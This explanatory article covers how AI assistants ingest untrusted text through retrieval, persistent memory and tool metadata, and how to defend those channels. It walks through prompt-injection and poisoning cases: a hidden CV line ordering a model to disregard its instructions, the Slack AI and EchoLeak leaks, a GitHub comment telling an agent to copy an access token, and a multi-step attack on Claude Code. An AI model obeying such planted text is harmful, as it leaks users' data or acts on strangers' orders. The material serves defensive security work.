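# Securing What an AI System Reads: Retrieved Documents, Memory Writes and Tool Metadata

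## How outside content reaches a language model

An AI system built on a language model acts on a lot of text that its developers didn't write. A company's support assistant, for instance, may search a collection of documents, reread notes it saved about a customer last month, and consult a list of tools that another firm maintains. Anyone who can write to one of these sources has some influence over what the assistant does. Security teams have therefore begun to list the sources and harden them, as they would a network port or a web form.

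A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, appends it and repeats. Documents, memories and tools can affect the answer only if ordinary software around the model copies text from them into the sequence.

### The context window

Engineers call that sequence the *context window*, which is everything the model reads before it produces its next output. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, compares it to a working memory in its documentation page *Context windows*, and distinguishes it from the training data, the large body of text the model learned from beforehand. The window includes the developer's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), all the messages so far, any documents and images, the definitions of the tools and the results those tools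 return. It also includes the model's own output, which becomes part of the input on the next turn. Most of Anthropic's current models accept a million tokens, the length of several long novels, so an application can copy in a lot of outside text, although Anthropic warns that accuracy falls as the window fills.

Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, write the assembly as a function:

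$$C = \mathcal{A}(c_{\text{instr}}, c_{\text{know}}, c_{\text{tools}}, c_{\text{mem}}, c_{\text{state}}, c_{\text{query}})$$

The components are the system instructions, retrieved knowledge, tool definitions, saved memories, the current state of the user or the surroundings, and the user's request. The function $\mathcal{A}$ formats the pieces and joins them end to end. A model with parameters $\theta$ then produces an output $Y$ of $T$ tokens with probability

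$$P_\theta(Y \mid C) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, C)$$

The second expression matters more to a security team because it contains only $C$, with the six components no longer separate. Applications mark where each piece begins and whose it is, but the marks are more tokens in the same sequence, and a model follows them only through a tendency learned in training.

OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, tries to strengthen that habit by training its models to rank conflicting instructions by source. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order as system messages first, then the developer, then the user, and tool output last. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the company's software inserts tool definitions into the system message. The template in Anthropic's *Define tools* puts them ahead of the developer's system prompt. An outside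 supplier's description of its tool therefore sits among the most trusted text in the window, while the tool's output ranks lowest.

### One request, from question to answer

A company that sells espresso machines might run a support assistant on its website. In this example, the assistant searches an index of help articles, product manuals and posts from the company's public customer forum. It keeps *persistent memory*, a store that it writes to in one session and reads from in later ones, so that returning customers don't have to repeat themselves. It also opens and updates repair tickets through a tool that an outside supplier runs. The tool connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to get tools and data from separate servers.

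When a customer types that her machine is showing error E4 again and asks for a repair, the model's context window already contains *tool metadata*. The application fetched this text from the supplier's server before she wrote anything. It includes the name of each available function, a description, annotations, and a schema listing its parameters.

Next comes the search. Copying relevant passages into the window in this way goes by the name *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. The application converts the question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of all the passages in the index. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, give the score of a passage $T_i$ for a question $Q$ as

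$$S(Q, T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T_i))$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the programs that compute the embeddings and $\mathrm{Sim}$ is a standard measure of closeness between two lists of numbers. The $k$ passages with the highest scores go into the window. The score measures resemblance in meaning, and authorship doesn't enter into it. Say that $k$ is five and the search returns a page of the manual, a help article and three forum posts.

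The application then looks up its saved notes on this customer, which show that she reported the same error in August and prefers email. Systems differ in how much they load at this point. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code, a programming agent, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its saved notes into the context, whichever comes first.

The application then joins everything together and sends it to the model. The model first outputs a *tool call*, which is structured text that names a function and supplies its arguments. This one requests the customer's open tickets. The model cannot run the function, so, as OpenAI describes the cycle, the application runs it and sends the model a second request containing the output. The model then either answers or makes another call. Here, the ticketing system returns the text of two old tickets, including their comments. On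 the next pass, the model issues a call that opens a repair ticket, and on the pass after that, it writes a reply to the customer. When the conversation ends, the application saves a note about it to persistent memory, which is called a *memory write*.

By this time the model has read text from the developers, the customer, the company's technical writers, three strangers on a forum, its own earlier sessions, the supplier, and whoever commented on the tickets. In many newer systems the model runs the searches itself through tool calls, and may run several. The passages then arrive as tool results, but the same people wrote them.

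### Ingestion surfaces

An *ingestion surface* is any channel through which content not written by the system's developers enters the model's context or a store that later feeds it. Because the definition includes stores, a forum post becomes a security concern for the support assistant when the indexing software picks it up, which may be months before a search returns it.

The term does not cover training data, which shaped the model's parameters before the company deployed the assistant. To corrupt training data, an attacker has to plant text, for example on public web pages, before the model's makers collect it. Zou and colleagues make the same distinction for their own attack, which leaves the model and the retriever unchanged and needs only a few new texts in the knowledge base.

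Read literally, the definition also covers the user's own prompt, since the developers didn't write that either. The prompt is kept separate because the assistant exists to carry out the user's requests, within limits, whereas a forum poster has no standing to request anything on her behalf. This separation breaks down when she pastes in text from elsewhere or attaches a file, because those words come from a third person.

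Model outputs become input on the next turn, although they are not an attack surface in themselves. A memory write can also carry them into later sessions, along with anything they absorbed from a passage an attacker wrote.

For the support assistant, the people who can write to each input are these:

| Input | What it contains | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Rules on tone, refunds and escalation | The company's developers |
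| User message | The question, plus pasted text and attachments | The customer, and the authors of anything she pastes or attaches |
| Retrieved passages | Help articles, manuals, forum posts | Employees with editing rights, the manuals' authors, anyone with a forum account |
| Saved memories | Notes from this customer's earlier sessions | The assistant, and through it anyone whose text was in the window when it saved the note |
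| Tool metadata | Function names, descriptions, schemas, annotations | The supplier, and anyone who breaks into the supplier's server |
| Tool results | Ticket text and comments | The supplier, support staff, customers, and anyone who can email the address that creates tickets |

The developers fully control only the first row. People who have never had an account with the company can add content through several of the others. Other deployments have similar routes. Zou and colleagues list Wikipedia edits, fake news posts and malicious websites as routes into public knowledge bases, and a dishonest employee as the route into a private one.

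Teams tend to guard what users type more carefully than what the system retrieves. *RAG security* (Schneider, 2026), a consultant's account of reviewing such systems, describes teams that spend hours filtering user input and then accept the document pipeline unchecked because they consider it internal data. That is one practitioner's impression, but he supports it with a good example. In August 2024 researchers disclosed a flaw in Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace messaging service Slack, which answered questions partly from messages in public channels. An attacker with an account in the workspace could post a message containing instructions, so the malicious text was itself internal data. When the assistant retrieved that message to answer a colleague's question, it could be led to build a link that leaked data from the colleague's conversation. Slack patched the flaw on the day it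 acknowledged it and reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The Slack attack is a case of *prompt injection*, a term the programmer Simon Willison coined in September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, a model OpenAI then offered to developers, would abandon a translation task if the sentence to be translated contained a different instruction. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) explained that developers were building products by joining a fixed instruction to whatever the user typed, so a user could type a new instruction. This is the *direct* form, in which the attacker is the user. The damage is often embarrassment. Within days, for example, people got a recruitment company's Twitter bot to post threats.

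An attacker can carry out *indirect prompt injection* without access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One applicant adds a line to his CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve him for interview, and he hides the line, for example by setting it in white type on a white page. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the software that extracts the text for the model generally discards colour, so the hidden line enters the context window alongside the applicant's work history. If the model follows it, the applicant has instructed a system he has never logged into, without the knowledge of the recruiter, who is the actual user.

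In *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on real products, including the GPT-4 version of Microsoft's Bing Chat. When a user opened Bing Chat beside a web page, invisible text on the page could steer the assistant. They sorted the delivery routes by how much the attacker has to do. An attacker can leave text on a website or in a code repository for a search to find, email it to an assistant that processes the inbox, or persuade a user to paste it in. They also noted that an injection that makes an assistant copy it into memory would survive into later sessions.

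Planted instructions of this sort now appear on the open web, but rarely. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses in which Khodayari and colleagues confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one address in 100,000. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. The average rate is a poor guide to the risk for a particular target, however, because an attacker who wants to reach the espresso company's assistant will post on the company's forum.

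### Injected instructions and planted facts

An attacker can also plant false information without including any instructions. In PoisonedRAG, an attack developed by Zou and colleagues, the attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, such as "Tim Cook" for the name of OpenAI's chief executive, and adds a few passages to the knowledge base. Each passage must resemble the question closely enough for the search to return it, and must lead the model to the chosen answer when the model relies on it. Placing such content where a system will later rely on it is called *poisoning*, a term that also covers planted instructions.

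Many defences look for instructions, so they can miss poisoned passages that contain none. Rai, a single independent researcher, trained a small model to read a user's question together with the retrieved text and flag passages whose instructions conflict with what the user wants. This is difficult because harmless documents contain instructions too. A support manual consists largely of commands, and a sentence about deleting earlier output is harmless in the guide to a disk utility but malicious in a news story. On 659 held-out examples, the detector caught 99.4% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the benign ones. The 99.4% probably overstates the detector's performance, because the examples were synthetic and of the same kind as the training data. On passages from PoisonedRAG, its detection rate fell to nearly zero. That result is easier to believe, because the passages come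 from somebody else's benchmark and contain no instructions to detect.

A planted fact has less effect when the system has something to check it against. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) tested this on AI security agents, which read public write-ups of software vulnerabilities and then try to exploit those vulnerabilities. The agents rejected false claims about well-documented vulnerabilities. But they consistently adopted false claims about vulnerabilities newer than the model's training data when the only way to check was to run the target software. Prompting the agents to verify claims, or retrieving from several sources, helped where better evidence existed but did much less where it was sparse.

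A similar distinction applies to the espresso company's assistant. A forum post that misstates the warranty period contradicts the company's published terms, and the search may well return both. A post claiming that owners must call a certain number about a fault discovered last week contradicts nothing in the index. A planted fact can also lead the assistant to take a wrong action. Suppose a post states that customers who report error E4 are entitled to a replacement without returning the old machine. The statement contains no instruction, so a filter that screens for instructions would let it through, but an assistant that relies on it and can open tickets may well arrange the replacement.

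## How securing a model's inputs differs from conventional application security

The espresso company's website probably has a database, and its developers know how to stop a visitor from taking it over. In the post that contains the CV example, David C argues that the same methods mostly don't protect the support assistant, and that people with a background in web security often misjudge prompt injection because it looks so familiar.

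He argues that prompt injection may never have a complete cure. Older injection flaws arise when software runs data as if it were instructions, and developers fix them by keeping the two apart. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next token from the text so far. He concludes that designers should assume some attacks will succeed, limit the harm those attacks can do, and keep language models out of systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

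Since he wrote in December 2025, developers and independent researchers have published many more measurements, and some results are good enough that one news outlet has asked whether the problem is nearly solved.

### How a database keeps data and instructions apart

Suppose a company's website lets customers look up their orders by surname. A careless developer builds the database query by pasting whatever the customer types into a line of SQL, the language used to query the database. SQL uses quotation marks to show where a value ends, so a visitor can type a quotation mark to end the surname early and then add his own commands. Because the database receives everything as one line, it runs those commands too. This attack is called *SQL injection*, and it can expose or alter everything in the database.

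A *parameterised query* removes the flaw. The developer writes the query with a placeholder where the surname belongs:

```sql
SELECT order_id, status FROM orders WHERE surname = ?
```

The engine parses this line, which fixes the operation as a lookup in one table. The surname arrives separately, and the engine only compares it with the surnames on file. Because the visitor's text never passes through the parser, no choice of characters can turn it into a command. The developer doesn't need to know how attackers phrase their input.

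Browsers have a similar weakness. If a forum member's post contains a script and the forum copies the post into its pages unaltered, each reader's browser will run the script with that reader's access to the site. This is *stored cross-site scripting*. Developers prevent it by *output encoding*, which replaces the few characters that can begin HTML code with codes that only display those characters. David C also cites buffer overflows, in which input spills into memory that a program later executes, and points to ARM processors that tag memory by purpose and enforce the tags.

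For any single query, a developer can know that the SQL injection flaw is gone, and the comparison with language models requires only that, even though attacks persist elsewhere. Malwarebytes, a security company, dates the first documented case to 1998 and notes that attacks still occur 27 years later. By David C's account, they peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made them rare on websites. These attacks succeed where a developer didn't apply the remedy or where the remedy doesn't cover the input. For example, a placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a column, so a developer who lets visitors choose how to sort a list has to check the choice against the permitted names.

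The more important limit here is that a parameterised query stops a database from running a surname as a command but doesn't check whether the surname is correct. Even a perfect equivalent for language models would do nothing about the forum post that invents a replacement policy. David C's argument concerns only injected instructions.

### What a language model does instead

An application can't send a language model a query with a placeholder for outside text, because the model's actions aren't fixed before it reads that text.

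The separation would also be hard to define. A database only has to compare a surname with others, but the support assistant has to let outside text change its behaviour, because that is why the company retrieves it. If the manual's advice for error E4 is to descale the machine first, the assistant should pass that on before it opens a repair ticket. If a comment on an old ticket records that the customer has moved house, the courier should go to the new address. An attacker can write text in exactly the same form as the manual's advice or the ticket comment.

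David C's premise is about how a model works, though, and that doesn't settle how it behaves. Training determines which tokens a model is likely to predict, so a model could in principle learn to disregard strangers' instructions so consistently that the lack of a parser wouldn't matter in practice. He doesn't rule this out. He says that prompt injection "may never" have a total remedy, and he describes the current defences as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. How well they work has to be measured. Even a very good result would give less assurance than a parameterised query, because a developer can see that the query is safe by reading it, while a test of a model covers only the attacks that somebody thought to try.

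### The inherently confusable deputy

David C suggests comparing prompt injection to the *confused deputy* problem rather than to code injection. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges induces to use them on his behalf. For example, a compiler on a shared computer may have permission to write to the billing records so that it can log each use. An ordinary user can't touch those records, but he can ask the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler, which has the necessary permission, overwrites the records.

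The usual fix is to make the program use the requester's permissions whenever it carries out their request. The compiler would then open the log with its own permissions and the output file with the user's, so the attempt to overwrite the records would fail. This works because the compiler's code tracks which file name came from whom.

The support assistant is a deputy as well, since it can update repair tickets and a forum poster can't. If a forum post leads the assistant to change a ticket, the poster has used the assistant's authority. The cure can't be applied here because the model's tool call carries no record of whether the customer's words, the manual or the forum post caused it, and asking the model for its reasons only produces more generated text. That is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He warns that, in the worst case, an attacker can do anything that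 direct access to the assistant's tools would allow.

A designer who can't tell on whose behalf the model is acting can still assume the worst case. David C cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. Applied strictly, the rule would let an assistant that has read a forum post do only what a forum member may do. That would protect the tickets, but it would also stop the assistant from opening the repair the customer asked for, so in practice a designer has to separate reading from acting.

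### Marking untrusted text

The easiest defence to add inside the model's own input is to tell the model which text to distrust. The application puts each retrieved passage between tags, or inserts an unusual character between its words, and uses the system prompt to tell the model to treat marked text as material to work on and never as instructions. Microsoft calls its version *spotlighting* and, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, uses it together with hardened system prompts. David C recommends marking to make attacks harder, and mentions that Microsoft's tests found a benefit.

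Ordinary software adds the marks, so they can be accurate, but whether the model follows them depends on a learned tendency. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 figures are for whole models and don't isolate the effect of marking, so the evidence on marking is a little older. Testers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the goal the test sets for the attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, including marking, against attackers who adapted to each one. Success rates were above 90% against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most of them had reported rates near zero.

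### Training models to resist

Training tries to strengthen the model's tendency to ignore injected instructions. In outline, one model writes injections into emails, web pages and tool results, and a second model reads them while working on a task. The developer rewards the attacking model when an injection succeeds, and the defending model when it ignores the injection and finishes the task. OpenAI's attacking model is called GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, reports the result of scaling up this training. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, 0.21% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 3.77% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

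TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real breach. They also depend heavily on the environment. In another test, OpenAI filled a simulated message board with improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information, and repeatedly revised it to tempt the models. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra followed none of them, although it engaged with the board in 27% of runs.

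An outside benchmark gives higher rates than OpenAI's average. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, runs public competitions in which people attack AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes, reported on one of these competitions. Gray Swan and its partners built the benchmark from a new round of such attacks. Each attack tries to make the agent do something harmful that can't be undone, such as leak private data, destroy data or make a payment. Anthropic ran 1,130 of the attacks for the Claude Opus 5 system card, published in July 2026. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once against Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol.

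OpenAI's run in September used a larger set of 1,810 attacks and gave 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. The two results for Sol differ by seven points, so Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%. Anthropic also tested its models without additional safeguards, while OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on.

OpenAI's own models even rank differently in the two tests. Of the three GPT-5.6 variants, Luna did best in OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, with 2.94% of indirect attacks succeeding. It did worst in Anthropic's run of the Gray Swan benchmark, at 43.9% within 15 attempts. This may be because OpenAI also uses GPT-Red for training, and a model may learn the habits of a particular attacker.

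Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. PISmith had found 7,132 attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282. The researchers then tested both copies against three kinds of attack that neither had seen. At worst, attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and in 11 against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

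The sample was small, at forty tasks, and the researchers chose these because simple attacks had already succeeded on them. Still, the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried. They suspect that a tool that finds a working trick tends to keep rewording it, so thousands of examples may fix only a few vulnerabilities.

PIPETTE rewards the attack tool for using techniques it hasn't used before, and trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. After this training, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average on AgentDojo, a public test of everyday agent tasks. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections did better, as they usually do. The hardened Qwen3-4B also finished slightly more tasks than the original when there was no attack (64.95% against 61.86%). Task completion matters because a model can score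 well on security by giving up whenever something looks suspicious.

### Screening inputs and actions

A *classifier* is a separate model, usually a small one, that scores how likely a piece of text is to contain an injection. If the score passes a threshold, the application warns the user, stops the task, or drops the text before it reaches the main model, so that the main model doesn't have to resist the injected instruction.

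When a filter discards a whole document to block an injected instruction, the model also loses the document's legitimate content. In the Waterloo group's tests, the classifier PromptGuard blocked slightly more of one attack than PIPETTE did, but it discarded whole emails and documents, and the agent it protected completed only 16.19% of users' tasks. That could serve an attacker who only wants to stop an assistant from reading certain emails.

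Attackers can also disguise the text. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a test of Manus, an agent that people connect to their email. Manus recognised a plainly worded hidden instruction and warned the owner. When researchers at Salt Labs wrote the instruction in an obscure encoding, the agent decoded and ran it before any warning appeared. Manus has since fixed that flaw.

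Anthropic uses classifiers called *probes* to inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In a setting called *auto mode*, another classifier examines the model's tool calls and blocks those that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both checks. The combination was tested in a browser on 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. At least one attempt succeeded in 71 scenarios against Claude Mythos 5 without these safeguards, while no attempts succeeded with auto mode on.

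The probes alone gave less consistent results. They clearly helped Opus 5 in coding tasks, but in the same tests, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 11 of 40 scenarios with the probes on and in 8 with them off. That difference is probably due to chance, as some of these percentages are based on few scenarios.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a later, harder test of auto mode. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to attack Claude Code with auto mode on, and the firm reported a success rate of 0.00% across 72 scenarios, each run ten times. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time with his own attack, on a small sample. He set up a website so that an ordinary request to summarise a page led the agent through a series of individually sensible steps, the last of which was running a file he had supplied.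 The website contained no order to do anything harmful, so a classifier that looks for injected instructions would have little to find, as with a planted fact. The firm's figure may well have been accurate for its 72 scenarios.

### Attack success rates measured in 2026

In the table below, each percentage for several attempts is the chance that at least one succeeds. The Claude results are from models using extended thinking, Anthropic's term for reasoning at length before answering.

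| Test | Model | Attempts allowed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 1,130 attacks (Anthropic, July) | Claude Opus 5, no added safeguards | 1 | 0.2% |
| | | 15 | 2.0% |
| The same | GPT-5.6 Sol, as publicly available | 1 | 3.1% |
| | | 15 | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 1,810 attacks (OpenAI, September) | GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | 15 | 8.5% |
| Coding tasks (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5 | 200 per scenario | 13 of 40 scenarios; 4 of 40 with probes |
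| Graphical computer use (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5 | 200 per scenario | 1 of 14 scenarios, with or without probes |
| Browser use (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5 | 10 per scenario | 11 of 129 scenarios; none with auto mode |
| Tasks known to be vulnerable (Help Net Security, November) | Three models trained with PIPETTE | About 250 | Up to 10% of 40 tasks |

Prompt injection success rates have fallen a long way in a year. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred, and that the model did better than its competitors. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attacker with 200 attempts at Opus 4.6 in a graphical environment succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Under similar conditions,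 attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in one scenario in 14.

The decline in attack success rates has been uneven. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but its successor, Opus 4.8, was compromised in 23 of 40 coding scenarios by an attack tool that Gray Swan improves through practice against earlier models. A harder test seems a more likely explanation than a much weaker model. A low success rate therefore applies to a particular attacker at a particular time.

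Newer models have mostly kept the gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes it as the company's most robust model at the time on the Gray Swan benchmark, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. A support assistant is more likely to run on a small, cheap model, and results there are also fairly good. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's larger models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did less well than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mainly in graphical tasks.

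Anyone who compares such figures also has to check what the testers counted as a success. *第二週回顧* (Eric, 2026), a post in a Taiwanese series on testing language model applications, reports on ten kinds of attack against one summarising program. In one run, the output contained the exact string meant to reveal a successful attack, but the model had only quoted it while refusing.

### Whether better rates change the advice

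The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes the browser result as a possible solution to the largest security flaw in AI agents, but notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the flaw may never be fully solved. Anthropic's own argument for optimism is that its testers could refine an attack directly against the test scenarios and try each one many times, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target system and risks detection with each attempt.

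That is a fair point about a private agent inside a company. It applies less well to the espresso company's assistant, because anyone can open a chat window, post on the forum and see how the assistant responds. Scale also helps the attacker, as Anthropic itself points out, because one page can affect every agent that reads it. If an injected page succeeded 0.2% of the time and 10,000 agents read it, about 20 would follow the instruction. A bank would not accept a login form with the same failure rate, which would let in one wrong password in 500. PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, to have successfully attacked leading models from every provider, but it sells security services and so has an interest in finding such attacks.

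The claim that a complete cure may never come therefore still stands. But the case for reducing the likelihood of an attack, and not only its impact, has become much stronger since David C made it. In Anthropic's comparison, attack success rates within 15 attempts ranged from 2.0% to 43.9% across models, so a team can change its exposure considerably by choosing a different model. It would still be unwise to rely on that choice alone to stop a stranger's post from triggering a refund.

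Some designs restore the missing separation outside the model. In CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, and in Microsoft's FIDES, ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and limits which actions it may influence. These systems count against the idea that nothing can be guaranteed, but they are consistent with David C's view of the model itself, and he recommends safeguards of this type. Their guarantees cover only actions, so an assistant can still give a customer a false answer taken from a poisoned page.

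### Stored scripts and supply chains as analogies

Stored cross-site scripting is the classic flaw most similar to what can happen to the support assistant. In both, the attacker writes something to a store, often one open to the public, and waits. The victim triggers the attack by doing something ordinary, and the harmful step uses the victim's authority, not the attacker's. A team that has dealt with the web version will already know to ask who can write to each store and who reads from it later, and the same questions apply here.

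Encoding, which protects web pages from stored scripts, does not carry over to a model's inputs. It works because HTML has a published grammar in which only a few characters can begin a piece of code. Ordinary language has no such characters, and as the Manus case illustrates, a capable model can also decode text that a filter would not recognise. Cleaning up is harder too. When a developer corrects a faulty page template, every stored script on that page becomes harmless at once, including the ones nobody has found. A poisoned index has no such template, so the team has to track down the passages themselves, along with any notes the assistant saved after reading them.

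Tool descriptions and bought-in documents have more in common with a *software supply chain*, the packages written by other people that a program depends on. Development teams protect themselves by *pinning* each package: they record its exact version and a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, and their software rejects anything that doesn't match. A tool description shouldn't change without notice, so a team can pin it in the same way. A pinned ticket comment or search result would be useless, however, because the assistant needs the current one. Pinning also shows only that a text is the one a reviewer approved, and the reviewer may have missed something.

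The analogy with software packages is weakest when it comes to review. A package does much the same thing wherever it runs, so one competent reviewer can vouch for it to many users. The effect of a tool description or a forum post depends on the model that reads it and on everything else in the context window. Suppliers update models often, and a text that was harmless with last month's model may be harmful with its replacement.

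The last step of Rehberger's attack on Claude Code exploited a conventional flaw. The agent wrote a small program and ran it in an attacker-controlled folder, where the program loaded the attacker's file in place of a standard component. Developers have long known about this kind of substitution and have conventional ways to prevent it, such as running code in an isolated environment that contains only approved components.

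### Which conventional practices carry over

| Practice | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | In part | Software can still check anything with a defined form, such as a file's type and length, an order number or the presence of invisible characters. It can't establish whether a sentence in free text will act on the model as an instruction. |
| Deny-lists | Hardly at all for text | Attackers can reword or encode an instruction in endless ways, and David C warns against filters that block known phrases. Lists of blocked web addresses or file fingerprints remain useful, because those have to match exactly. |
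| Output encoding | For what the model writes, but not for what it reads | Encoding stops a browser from running a script in the assistant's answer. It won't necessarily stop a harmful link like the one in the Slack AI case. On the input side, no encoding leaves a passage readable to the model and also guarantees that the model won't follow it. |
| Least privilege | Yes, and it matters more | Narrow permissions limit the harm however the attack gets in. Since a tool call doesn't reveal whose words prompted it, the team should set permissions to suit the least trusted text that the model reads. |
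| Dependency pinning | For tool metadata and fixed documents | A fingerprint reveals an unannounced change. It doesn't help with content that has to stay current, and a text can have a different effect after a change of model. |
| Patching | In part | A supplier can close a particular route, as Manus did, and newer models often resist better. But retraining on more examples can leave other routes open: in three of four tests that Help Net Security described, the larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence. |
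| Penetration testing | Yes, but a clean result means less | Testers find real holes. They have to repeat each attack, because a model may resist it nine times and follow it the tenth, and to test again after every change of model. The 0.00% that Heaton discussed covered 72 scenarios and not the one that Rehberger invented. |
| Logging | Yes, with more to record | David C suggests keeping enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Attackers usually need several tries to refine an injection, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early sign of one. |

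## Making an inventory of everything the system reads

A team can restrict, pin or test an input only if it knows about it. Bahmad (2026), in *Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow*, gives an invented but realistic example of a team that missed one. The team builds a support bot that searches a knowledge base, attacks the chat box thoroughly, and scans the bot's answers for passwords and personal data. All the tests pass. After launch, someone with write access to the knowledge base adds a document with a hidden instruction to return sensitive identifiers, and the next customer to ask a suitable question gets them. Bahmad, who manages penetration testers at the security firm NVISO, blames the scope of the tests rather than the tools, since the test plan didn't mention the knowledge base and so nobody tested it.

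### Tracing the context window back to its writers

The text the model actually received is a better starting point than an architecture diagram, which many reviews use and which shows the connections the designers intended. A developer can save complete requests and trace each piece of text back to a person or an organisation, asking which software put it there, where that software got it, and who could have changed it on the way.

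Freelancers at a translation agency can edit text that the espresso company's support assistant reads. They work in an agency folder that synchronises with the company's shared folder of help articles. An indexing job copies the articles from the shared folder into the index overnight, and the search software copies passages from the index for the assistant. The diagram might still label this source "help articles (staff only)".

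The saved requests should include scheduled jobs, failed tool calls, messages with attachments, and conversations so long that the application had to shorten them, because each brings in text that an ordinary exchange doesn't. Even a good sample shows only what the system read that week, so it would miss a malicious post that is in the index but that no search has returned yet. The team therefore also has to use the configuration to list every connector, indexing job, tool server and memory store. As a check, it can plant a harmless, unique phrase wherever outsiders can write, such as a forum signature or an email subject line, and watch for it in later requests.

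The developer needs the raw text, because it can contain words that people don't see, like the hidden line in the applicant's CV. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a bug report that someone filed in July 2026 about Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, on the code-sharing site GitHub. In a browser, it looked like an ordinary complaint about special characters in a key. The raw text also included an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display. It contained instructions for the project's own issue-sorting agent to copy an access token to a place from which a later step could leak it.

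Tracing backwards identifies who writes what the system reads, but the team also has to trace forwards to the damage that could result. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a guide from the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, includes a question for each direction: which untrusted data or instructions can change the model's behaviour, and what the model can read, disclose, modify or trigger and with whose privileges.

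### Sources that reviews miss

Outsiders regularly write to a company's shared drives, ticket queues and calendars, though reviewers tend to count these as internal because the company owns them. Anyone can email a ticket address or send a calendar invitation. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) describes a case called GeminiJack, in which instructions in shared documents or calendar entries led Google's enterprise search assistant to send data to an outside server. In EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft disclosed in June 2025, the attacker only had to send an email. Bahmad recounts that Copilot picked up the email's hidden instructions during a later search, without the victim clicking on anything. Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that some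 attacks may need no user input.

File names and error messages are easy to overlook because few people think of them as content. An application may put an attachment's name in the context window even if it refuses to open the file. Error messages often include the input that caused the error. For example, if a ticketing system can't find a ticket matching an email's subject line and repeats that line in its error message, the model reads words chosen by the email's sender.

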